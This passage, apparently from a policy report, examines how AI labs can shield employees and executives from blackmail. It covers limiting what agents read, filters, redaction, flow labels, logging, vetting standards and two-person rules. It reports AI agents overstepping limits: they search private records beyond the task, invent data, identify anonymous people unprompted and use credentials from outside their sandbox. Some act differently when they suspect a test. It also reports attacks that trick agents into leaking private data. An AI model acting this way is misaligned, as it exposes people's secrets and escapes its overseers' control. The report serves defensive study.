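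Telling an agent which files to use protects private records much less than blocking its access to the others. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a short document for filling in a web form but left other private records within reach. The form asked for something that wasn't in the document. Many agents searched the private records, and some then entered far more than the form required. Others invented an email address. Agents told to use only approved sources and leave missing fields blank disclosed less but completed only about 30% of their tasks, and some still opened the private records.

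### Filters that pass on only the needed fields

A filter between the agent and the data takes in a record or web page and passes on only the parts the task needs, such as a date and an order number.

*Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's device. The filter showed the agent only 12% of a web page's elements while keeping more than 99% of those the agent needed to act on. Web pages suit this method because buttons and forms are already separate from the surrounding text.

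Email is harder to filter because a private remark can appear in the same paragraph as the information the agent needs. The basic filter in *ToolMinimize* (2026), which cleans the data an agent sends to its tools, removed nothing from the body of an email, even when it mentioned a recent job loss. A more advanced version reads the text and removes irrelevant details. This filter has access to the private details, so it should run locally, keep no memory and have no way to send messages. A general-purpose model may not work well as the filter. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o clean the data before the agent saw it, but the results were poor.

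A filter can also check what the agent is about to send. Cheong and colleagues had a second model compare each completed form with the approved document and clear any optional field containing information that wasn't in the document. This removed almost all of the excess information without reducing the number of completed tasks. It failed mainly when an agent put private details in a required field, which the checker wasn't allowed to clear. Because the filter doesn't limit what the agent reads, it would protect an executive from websites that collect too much information but not from the agent itself.

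### Redaction and pseudonyms

Redaction software blacks out names, addresses and similar details, or replaces them with labels such as "Person 14". An agent can still follow the redacted conversation but should not be able to identify the people in it.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) tested how well removing or changing identifying details hides people's identities from agents that can search the web. Wen and Li wrote 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people, and removed the names. They then tested further protections on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one agent had already identified. Without these protections, agents identified the right person 75.1% of the time on average. Standard software for masking names and places reduced that only to 62.0%, because a job, a project and a few dates can be enough to identify someone. Replacing true details with plausible false ones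 reduced it to 34.2%, but an agent managing someone's affairs can't do its job with false dates and places.

Telling the agents not to identify anyone reduced the average to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the agent had already found it in its searches.

Redacting names doesn't protect the owner of a personal mailbox, because the agent knows whose mailbox it is. If an executive is having an affair, hiding the lover's name still lets the agent see that the executive is having one.

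### Short retention and separate stores

Deleting old messages, agent memories and chat logs on a schedule limits how far back an agent or a thief can look. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) traces this to the principle in data protection law that an organization should keep no more data than it needs for a stated purpose. If a mailbox gains about the same number of messages each month, a 90-day limit removes about 95% of the messages in a five-year archive. Scheduled deletion doesn't protect recent secrets, such as an affair that began last week, and copies of deleted messages may survive in other people's mailboxes.

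Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order exempted business customers with Enterprise accounts, and the duty to save new conversations ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Wen and Li's results suggest that removing those details may not hide everyone's identity.

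Personnel and medical records need stricter protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires US employers to keep certain medical information about staff in separate, confidential files. An employer can go further and keep all personnel and medical records, along with anything from an amnesty channel, in a system that has no connection to its general agents. An agent working for the human resources department would then have access only to the personnel store, not to ordinary mail.

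This protects the official record but not informal copies. An employee may tell a manager about a diagnosis on Slack, and a manager may save an investigator's notes in a shared folder for convenience. An employer should search for such copies before connecting an agent, while the main risk is still that a curious colleague finds them.

### Rules for where data may flow

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with the people who may receive it. The label follows the data when the agent copies or summarizes it, and a program outside the AI model blocks any message that would send the data to anyone else. For example, the agent can use a private message to answer its owner but can't quote it to a stranger.

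Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, showed why this program should be separate from the model. They tricked agents that relied on instructions to protect private data. In one attack, an outsider asked the agent to fill in its section of a shared page, and the agent treated the request as ordinary teamwork. In another, the outsider mixed true and false records and asked the agent to clean up the list, and the agent revealed which records were true by refusing to delete them. These and a third attack extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items from an agent with one of the stronger instruction-based defenses. With the researchers' own system of labels, the rate was at most 3.3% across all their tests.

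Confidentiality labels tend to spread. If an agent reads one confidential message while writing a report, the system may have to label the whole report, and anything based on it, as confidential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which everything carries every label and the labels become useless. The loss grows with the number of steps in a task, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Splitting the work among several agents slows the spread but adds connections to monitor. Ten agents that can all talk to each other have 45 connections, and 20 have 190.

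Labels can also fail because of software errors. In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Copilot summarize emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite labels that should have prevented this.

### What the protections cost

The tests used different tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they give some idea of how much usefulness an employer has to give up.

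| Protection | Tested by | Effect on private data | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instructions with worked examples (GPT-4o) | Zharmagambetov and colleagues | Tasks with a leak fell from 36.2% to 8.5% | Fell from 45.5% to 41.5% |
| Instructions to use only approved sources | Cheong and colleagues | Runs completed without excess disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3% | Fell to about 30% |
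| Check before a form goes out | Cheong and colleagues | Excess disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2% | Unchanged at 65% |
| Permissions chosen for each task | Noyan | Removed 84.4% of risk-weighted access | 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission |
| Basic field filter | *ToolMinimize* | Cut measured exposure by 81% to 92% | No loss in its main tests, but 60% completed on outside scenarios |
| Flow rules outside the model | Shim and colleagues | Leaked 0% to 3.3% of private items | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best other defense |

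Checks that run outside the agent mostly worked better than instructions and interfered less with the task. An agent following an instruction has to weigh finishing the task against protecting privacy, and it often shares too much or withholds too much. A separate program can block only the data that shouldn't leave while the agent keeps working.

### One executive's mailbox

Suppose an executive who can approve model releases asks an agent to reschedule a visit to a data center. The site manager has emailed to ask whether Thursday's visit can move to Friday. The executive is having an affair with a woman called Dana, and traces of it appear in several places:

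- The site manager's email ends, "Saw you and Dana at the Harbor Hotel. I won't tell your wife."
- The calendar for Friday has the entry "Dinner with Dana, Harbor Hotel, 7 p.m."
- A hotel receipt from six months ago is in an expenses folder.
- The executive and Dana exchanged affectionate emails last week.
- The security office has a note of the affair, which the executive disclosed.
- The agent's memory from last month includes "Keep Friday evenings free for Dana."

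The task requires only the site manager's request and the hours when the executive is free on Friday. Used alone, each protection hides some of the rest:

| Protection | What it hides from the agent | What the agent can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one email thread and this week's calendar | The receipt, the affectionate emails, the security note and the old memory | The site manager's last lines and the dinner entry |
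| Filter that reduces calendar entries to busy times | Who the dinner is with and where | All the emails, the security note and the memory |
| Redaction of names and places | Dana's name and the hotel's | That the executive is hiding something from his wife |
| Deletion after 90 days | The receipt | Everything recent |
| Separate personnel store | The security note | Everything else |
| Flow rules | Nothing | Everything, though it can't send the secret to others |

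Limited access and the calendar filter together leave only the end of the site manager's email exposed to the agent. A filter that passes on just the email's sender and the proposed day would remove that as well, so the agent could reschedule the visit without learning that Dana exists.

Flow rules would help even if the agent learned everything. They would probably let it write to the executive about his own affair, so it could still threaten him, but they would stop it from telling his wife or the board. In the report's first worked example, refusing a blackmailer had an expected loss of 60 because there was a 0.6 chance of exposure. If the rules cut that chance to 0.1, the expected loss from refusing would fall to 10. Complying would mean a loss of at least 30 from guilt and the risk of discovery, even if the secret never came out. The executive would have to know about the rules and trust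 them, so the employer should explain them in advance.

These limits don't work when the task itself involves the secret. If an executive who is having an affair asks the company's agent to book a hotel room for him and his lover, the request reveals the affair. A filter can't hide the details that reveal it, because the agent needs them to make the booking.

### Anonymous accounts on the open web

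An employer can limit what an agent reads at work, but its staff may already have posted some of the most damaging material about themselves publicly under false names. People use anonymous accounts to discuss debts, drug use and unhappy marriages because they expect nobody to connect the posts to them.

That expectation is now much less safe. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

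The researchers note that these people were easier to identify than most anonymous users because they had never tried to hide. The agent did worse on two groups of Reddit users, identifying between 25% and 52% of them. Someone who uses an anonymous account only for an embarrassing subject, and never mentions work, should be harder still to identify. But each attempt costs only a few dollars, so a blackmailer can try many accounts even if most attempts fail.

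In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied search histories that users never meant to publish. AOL had released about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users in 2006, with names replaced by numbers. The researchers chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent identified 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed their identities from public sources. Once a history is linked to a name, its searches about illness, lawsuits or money trouble can be used for blackmail.

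An agent may identify someone without being asked. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the user had asked only for an ordinary analysis. A privacy instruction reduced these identifications but also made the agent worse at its task.

Cutting off web access would help only partly. Three openly available models in Wen and Li's study identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 interview subjects without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. Those subjects had all posted about themselves under their own names, so someone who had not would be harder to identify. A blackmailer can also download such models and run them without an AI company's restrictions or monitoring.

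### When agents go around the limits

Access limits protect a secret only if the agent can't or won't get around them. Anthropic tests this by placing its models in a sandbox, a closed environment, with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

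This is a large improvement, but a company that gives an agent thousands of tasks can't ignore a rate of 3%. The test makes it unusually easy to break out, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen at work. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

Agents often take more access than they need, even when there are no restrictions to get around. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. This looks more like carelessness than disobedience, but an agent that carelessly opens a whole mailbox still learns what is in it.

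The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described most agent failures as "authority failures" in a comment to the US government, meaning that someone had allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do (FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026)). For private mail, this suggests keeping passwords and access keys where the agent can't find them, because an agent that looks outside its sandbox and finds a key to the mail server gains the access its employer tried to withhold.

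### Logs that hold secrets

An employer that wants to catch an agent looking for secrets or writing a threat has to record what the agent does. Wen and Li's results suggest that recording only its final messages is not enough, because an agent's searches can turn up a name that its answer leaves out. But a complete log also copies every private message the agent opened. After a year, the log could be a better source of blackmail material than any single mailbox. Software that records employees' messages to detect spies creates the same risk.

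People with access to such records have misused them. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to Congress 12 cases from the previous decade of staff deliberately misusing the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or love interests. In 2015 a Twitter employee working for Saudi Arabia looked up private data from thousands of accounts. The people who review an AI company's logs would be just as valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a blackmailer who controlled one of them could learn secrets about all the others.

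Deleting logs quickly reduces this danger but makes slow or subtle misconduct harder to find. One compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic normally deletes a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its safety systems have flagged the conversation, Anthropic can keep it for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

An employer could do something similar with an automated monitor that reads everything and saves only suspicious excerpts. Even this can produce a large archive. If agents run 10,000 sessions a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, it saves 36,500 excerpts a year, most of them probably innocent. Deleting excerpts after 30 days unless a reviewer finds a problem would keep the number at about 3,000. However, investigators couldn't search old sessions for kinds of misconduct that the monitor didn't recognize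 at the time.

Another compromise is to record which messages an agent opened, when, and whom it wrote to, without copying the text. Investigators can look up the originals if they need them, and once the employer deletes a message, the log reveals much less about it than a copy would. But the log can still reveal private facts. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) studied volunteers' phone records, which showed only whom they had called or texted and when, and correctly inferred that one of them had a heart condition. A record that an executive's agent opened six messages from a divorce lawyer would be just as revealing.

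Employers that need the full text could encrypt it and require two people from different departments to unlock a particular session for a stated reason. This preserves the evidence while making it hard for one reviewer to browse. It has the same weaknesses as other two-person rules, and a court can still demand the contents. An employer that only wants to know how people generally use its agents doesn't need individual records. Anthropic's Clio system, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, summarizes conversations without private details, groups similar ones and discards groups that are too small. The results can show that many employees ask about debt without identifying them.

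Some conversations, such as those with a counselor, an independent lawyer or the amnesty channel, should probably not be logged. A disloyal employee could exploit this, but people under pressure are unlikely to ask for help if they think the company's security staff or AI agents will read the request.

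## What transfers to AI developers

An AI developer can decide for itself what its agents may read. The other three practices come from governments, which can investigate people, rule on their clearances and decline to prosecute them. A company has few of these powers, although the US government has said it may help.

### Government help since June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, testing AI systems together and "assisting with personnel vetting". Agencies can therefore choose not to help with vetting, and the memorandum creates no rights that a company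 could enforce in court.

The 120 days ran out on October 3, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting service for AI companies. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the NSA told Axios, in a statement that did not mention vetting, that it was working with AI labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

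In other ways, the government has pulled back. According to IANS, the administration disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. After the Nvidia affair, Eichensehr (2026), in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, urged Congress to find out whether other important companies were unknowingly at risk, and to press those companies and the executive branch to improve their defenses. For now, a developer that wants to protect its custodians should expect to do most of the work itself.

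### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public plan for doing so is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's study on securing model weights. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The Institute for Security and Technology's draft paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that companies on their present path will probably not reach Security Level 5 before AI can automate AI research. Members of a nonprofit task force that includes AI companies, data center operators and former officials wrote the draft. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

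Under the draft, a company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and reviews the assignments each year.

| Level | Vetting | What the access agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The same, plus interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorization |
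| 5, for custodians of model weights | The same as level 4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company rescreens people at intervals that shorten from 18 months at level 1 to 13 months at level 5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raises a concern. Cleared US contractors complete a new questionnaire only every five years, but the government also runs automated checks on records that companies often can't see.

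The draft's dual authorization rule requires two people for sensitive operations on protected models and on the encryption keys that guard them. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be at level 5. A company can enforce the two-person requirement by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorized people must also be present in the rooms that hold the protected systems, and anyone below level 5 needs an escort there.

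Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private vetting is limited. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against such an attacker, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Private vetting probably can't be enough against a planted spy, since a company has no access to what intelligence agencies know about a candidate. It falls less short for blackmail, because the candidate knows much of the relevant information and the company mainly has to make it safe to disclose.

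The draft's disclosure form could itself expose people to blackmail. Every employee completes a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, so a company with 3,000 employees, of whom 60 handle weights, would collect personal information on 3,000 people to protect 60. The theft of the US government's clearance files showed the danger of holding such records. A receptionist with no sensitive access would take on this risk for almost no benefit. It would make more sense to reserve the full form for levels 4 and 5 and rely on ordinary background checks for everyone else.

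### What developers say they do

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Its safety policy at the time did not require those measures to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. That exclusion would have covered a custodian blackmailed into working for a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person. Both statements are old for this industry, and neither shows how carefully the second person checks.

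Recent public information is mostly about whom AI companies have hired and how they have restricted access to their offices. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles inside its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice presidents need permission to visit.

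*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, adds that OpenAI's counterintelligence recruitment rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. One of OpenAI's investigator jobs requires a US security clearance and eight years of experience.

These measures did not stop someone from hiding a recording device in an OpenAI executive conference room, which the company disclosed in October 2026. Some employees had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said the incident showed the need for tighter limits on what employees can access. A recording of executives talking freely could also give a blackmailer personal secrets,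 which controls on model weights would not prevent.

No leading developer seems to have published what happens to an employee who admits to a compromising secret. This information would be more useful for reducing blackmail than the number of former intelligence officers a developer employs.

### Self-disclosure to an employer

When self-disclosure works in government, it is because applicants can read the criteria and someone other than their manager applies them. A contractor's employee who gets an unfavorable decision can argue the case before a judge. At a company, the security team usually answers to the same executives as everyone else. In nearly all US states, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee who discloses an affair or a large debt has little legal protection against being fired for it.

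How much this matters depends on how likely the employee thinks dismissal is. Take the earlier example of a gay employee for whom losing the job was 60 of the 100 units of harm. Let *d* be the chance that the employer dismisses someone on learning their secret. When a blackmailer makes a demand, the expected harm is:

- 60*d* + 12 for reporting it
- 36*d* + 24 for refusing without reporting it
- 12*d* + 38 for complying

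Reporting is the least harmful choice if *d* is below 50%, and complying is the least harmful if *d* is above about 58%. The employee therefore needs only good reason to think they will probably keep the job, not a guarantee.

AI company employees may need much more reassurance than that, because many hold shares that they would forfeit by leaving. If those shares raised the harm of dismissal from 60 to 200, reporting would be the best choice only if *d* were below 15%. A company could reduce the problem by promising in the employment contract that anyone who loses sensitive access after an honest disclosure will keep their pay and continue to vest their shares. Employees could enforce that promise, unlike a verbal reassurance from the head of security.

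### What the law lets an employer ask

A company can't simply copy the government's questions. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life. The employer must explain the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, objects to letting candidates see counterintelligence assessments. His objection has some force when the report contains an informant's tip, but it has little bearing on self-disclosure, since people already know the secrets they have disclosed.

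Some security officers recommend polygraph tests, according to Huxiu. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting them. An employer may ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects that employee. The law also lets some federal agencies test contractors' staff. A developer could not use polygraphs for routine screening, but they may not have helped much. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

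Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't ask about a disability before making a job offer. After an offer, it can ask only if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. It needs a job-related reason to ask existing staff about one. Recovery from addiction can count as a disability. An employer that put the government's mental health questions on its application form would almost certainly break the law.

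European rules are stricter still. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about health and sex life. An employer needs specific legal grounds to collect it, and regulators doubt that an employee's consent is usually given freely enough to be valid. The GDPR also restricts the use of criminal records. Britain has kept similar rules, so these limits affect Google DeepMind's headquarters in London as well as American companies' offices in the EU. Thiergart and colleagues list screening non-US staff and monitoring employees in California and Illinois among their unsolved problems.

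These laws mostly restrict what an employer may demand, and leave it freer to hear what employees volunteer. A company could ask its custodians one voluntary question, such as whether they worry that someone could pressure them, and offer to discuss it confidentially. The question would miss people who prefer to say nothing, but they might well have lied on a long form. The company would still need legal advice on handling answers that reveal an illness.

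### An outside body that keeps the secrets

A company could avoid holding the secrets by paying an outside body to hear disclosures and tell it only whether to grant access. Occupational health doctors often work like this, telling an employer whether someone is fit for a job without naming the illness. The US clearance system is similar for contractors, whose employers generally learn the decision but not the details of the investigation.

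The body would need written criteria, a fixed deadline and a separate panel to hear appeals. It should also be difficult for one client to dismiss, or a company annoyed by a refusal could look for a more lenient adjudicator. The body could also be too cautious, because it would be blamed for approving someone who later gave in to blackmail, but nobody would notice the honest people it had refused. Publishing its refusal rate and the number of successful appeals each year would help reveal either problem.

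Colleagues can infer that someone has a secret even from a refusal given without reasons. Suppose a company needs 60 custodians, and the body refuses 5% of candidates. If the company nominates people one at a time, everyone who knows about a nomination can identify a refusal. The company could instead nominate 120 people and let the body choose 60 at random from the 114 it approves. The body would have refused only six of the 60 people left out, so the chance that any one of them had failed would be 10%. But twice as many people would have to disclose their secrets.

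Nobody seems to run a service like this for AI companies. If several companies shared one, it would become an obvious target for foreign intelligence agencies, so it should store its decisions and as little else as possible. California law might also treat the service as a reporting agency and give candidates the right to inspect their files. Inspection would be welcome for anything candidates had disclosed themselves, but awkward if the service also received government intelligence.

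### The dispute over foreign staff

Just Security suggests a similar division of work in which the government would keep sensitive findings and would give the company only a recommendation about access. The proposal is part of a dispute over whether foreign citizens should work on the most advanced models at all.

On June 12, 2026, a week after NSPM-11, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, even one in the United States, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

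The strongest security argument for a bar is that a person's situation can change after vetting. An employee who had no worrying contacts when vetted can get a call a year later from a police officer who is sitting with their parents. If the employee can copy a model's weights, one successful blackmail attempt is enough for the blackmailer to obtain them.

A bar would also exclude many people who pose no danger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. A bar would affect fewer of them than that, because many are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules don't count as foreign. But restrictions can also frighten people they don't cover. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities after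 a federal campaign against Chinese espionage, and 61% said they had considered leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

Forcing out a scientist can also hand their knowledge to a rival. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance over suspected Communist ties, then prevented him from leaving the country for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

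Graded vetting is a compromise, and other industries already use a version of it. Companies that handle controlled technology write plans setting out who may see what, and one US arms export rule allows some transfers to foreign employees after a check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Just Security would apply this to AI companies in three steps:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
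- People who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous abilities, would also have a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would have scrutiny modeled on SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

This seems better than a bar because it focuses on access and conduct rather than nationality. It would also cover citizens, who can have secrets and vulnerable relatives too. One weakness is that "substantive contacts" can include regular conversations with foreign nationals. An engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday could fail the check if she reports the calls and pass if she hides them. The company should therefore treat such a contact as a reason for extra protection, not exclusion.

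Companies also have limited freedom to impose their own ban. US law prohibits most employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. When export rules require a license, each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. US policy is to deny Chinese citizens licenses for weapons-related technical data. A company may therefore have to exclude them from some tests, such as those that try to get weapons designs out of a model, but not from using models in general.

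An employee who lost access because of a secret government recommendation could not see the reasons or correct a mistake. Being confused with someone of the same name could end their career. If agencies start helping with vetting under NSPM-11, an independent reviewer with a security clearance should be able to examine the evidence on the employee's behalf.

### Two-person rules where work moves fast

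The military can apply two-person rules to nuclear weapons partly because the crews follow fixed procedures, whereas AI researchers change their experiments all day. If 200 researchers each start ten jobs a day and every job needs a second person's approval, colleagues will have to approve 2,000 requests a day and will soon stop reading them.

Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by separating the weights from most of the research. Only tested and signed code can run in the isolated systems that hold protected weights, and nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers can experiment more freely on the wider internal network. The separation would still slow some important work, including studies of a model's internal workings that need direct access to the weights.

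A workable version for a company today would let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, and require a second person only for a short list of actions:

- exporting weights or the keys that protect them
- releasing a model outside the company
- turning off monitoring or deleting logs
- changing the list of approvers

There might be a few dozen such requests a week, so the second person would have time to ask questions. A limit on outgoing data adds protection that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the system can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take about five and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind but have not yet settled on a figure. A system that serves customers sends out far more data, so the limit works best where a company keeps models for internal use.

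Their rules for physical access could increase the number of targets. Each round-the-clock post needs about five employees, so keeping two level 5 people on duty at three data centers would take about 30. If each has the earlier 5% chance of giving in to blackmail, independently of the others, there is a 79% chance that at least one would and a 45% chance that at least two would. A company can reduce this danger by not letting the people who enter the server rooms approve exports, and by choosing each pair at random.

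AI agents are another reason to keep approvals out of ordinary software. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them during security tests, and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. An agent that stole two employees' passwords could pose as both of them. Each approver should therefore have to touch a physical security key, and should see a plain description of the request on a separate device.

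### Executives who can overrule the rule

Founders and chief executives are a harder problem, because they can order an approval, dismiss an approver who refuses or abolish the rule. Security teams have no veto, and about 90% of companies ignore the risk of compromised executives, according to Huxiu. The 90% sounds more like an impression than a count, but the problem remains even under the SL5 draft. The company's own security chief or a site security manager certifies its secure facilities, and either could answer to the person who wants an exception.

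Most executives don't need personal access to weights, so a company can start by not giving it to them. It can then require a 48-hour wait and an independent director's approval for any change to the two-person rule. The delay gives others time to object, and a blackmailer who has set a short deadline may find the executive less useful. The same director should have to approve the dismissal or transfer of anyone who has recently rejected a request.

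None of this helps much if the founder can replace the directors. In that case, someone outside the company, such as a trustee or an auditor, could hold one part of the key needed to export weights. Companies will probably resist giving an outsider a veto over their most valuable property. But the outsider could block an export without being able to carry one out, and would have no say in whether the company shut a model down.

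The September accord's emphasis on board oversight gives companies an opportunity to adopt such limits. Chief executives also have a personal reason to want them, because an executive who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that they have no power to release the weights is less worth threatening.

### Amnesty without immunity

The aviation reporting system works because the FAA has promised not to punish pilots in certain cases. An AI company can waive only its own penalties, so an employee who confessed to helping a blackmailer could still face criminal charges.

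A custodian who copied weights under threat could be charged with economic espionage. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, though he was not a blackmail victim. The company could not safely promise to keep the custodian's crime secret, because an agreement to conceal a crime may itself be illegal.

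The company's interests may also conflict with the employee's. Since 2016 the US Justice Department has offered leniency to companies that voluntarily disclose export control violations. A company might therefore protect itself by promptly turning in an employee who confesses, so the employee has good reason to speak to an independent lawyer before confessing.

Whistleblower laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or break the law. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not protect some custodians. The law might protect an employee who reports that a manager ignored a stolen password, but an employee who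 admits giving the password to a blackmailer could still be punished for having done so.

Protection elsewhere has much the same limit. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, but it does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, comes closer to protecting custodians who report their own compromise. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and a custodian's compromise could be such a lapse. But the bill would only ban retaliation for the report, and would not excuse what the custodian admits in it.

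An amnesty for what happens before a crime is much easier to offer. A company can promise in writing not to punish anyone for reporting a blackmail demand, for the secret behind it, or for minor rule-breaking that led to it, such as failing to report a foreign contact. Most of this doesn't require a prosecutor's agreement, and people can use it while a report can still prevent the theft.

For people who have already complied, the company could pay for an independent lawyer to approach prosecutors without naming the client and seek an agreement not to prosecute. Prosecutors can choose to make such agreements. In January 2024 the US attorney's office in Manhattan began offering not to prosecute certain people who disclosed financial crimes or corruption they had taken part in. A similar policy for coerced insiders at AI companies would be a valuable addition to the partnerships under NSPM-11,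 and probably easier to arrange than clearances for thousands of employees. The SL5 draft's personnel rules contain no amnesty, though a later version could add one.

### Agents the company runs itself

Developers can practice data minimization more easily than most employers. They control the models, the software around them and often the servers, so they don't have to ask a supplier or the government before blocking an agent from reading a mailbox. Data minimization also doesn't require employees to confess anything, and fewer of the legal limits on vetting apply to it.

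They also have more reason to do it. Just Security points out that internal versions of models are typically more capable than the public ones and have fewer restrictions. An engineer's private messages may therefore be accessible to an agent that is better at using them and has had less safety training. The air gap in the SL5 draft would keep agents on the isolated research network from reaching ordinary email, but it would not stop an office assistant outside that network from reading it.

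The main obstacle is that the company wants the same data for security. For export compliance, Just Security recommends recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. The SL5 draft calls for an insider-threat team of information security, personnel and legal staff. The US government guidance it builds on recommends using personnel records to spot warning signs such as conflicts with coworkers. Each step has a reasonable purpose, but together they could produce a detailed file on every custodian's private life, searchable by an AI agent.

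A company can keep those purposes apart. Export-control records need to cover the use of unreleased models on technical work, but not an engineer's conversation with the office assistant about a divorce. The insider-threat team can receive an alert that someone downloaded an unusual number of files without seeing that person's medical leave records. If the team needs personnel records for an investigation, someone outside it can approve the request.

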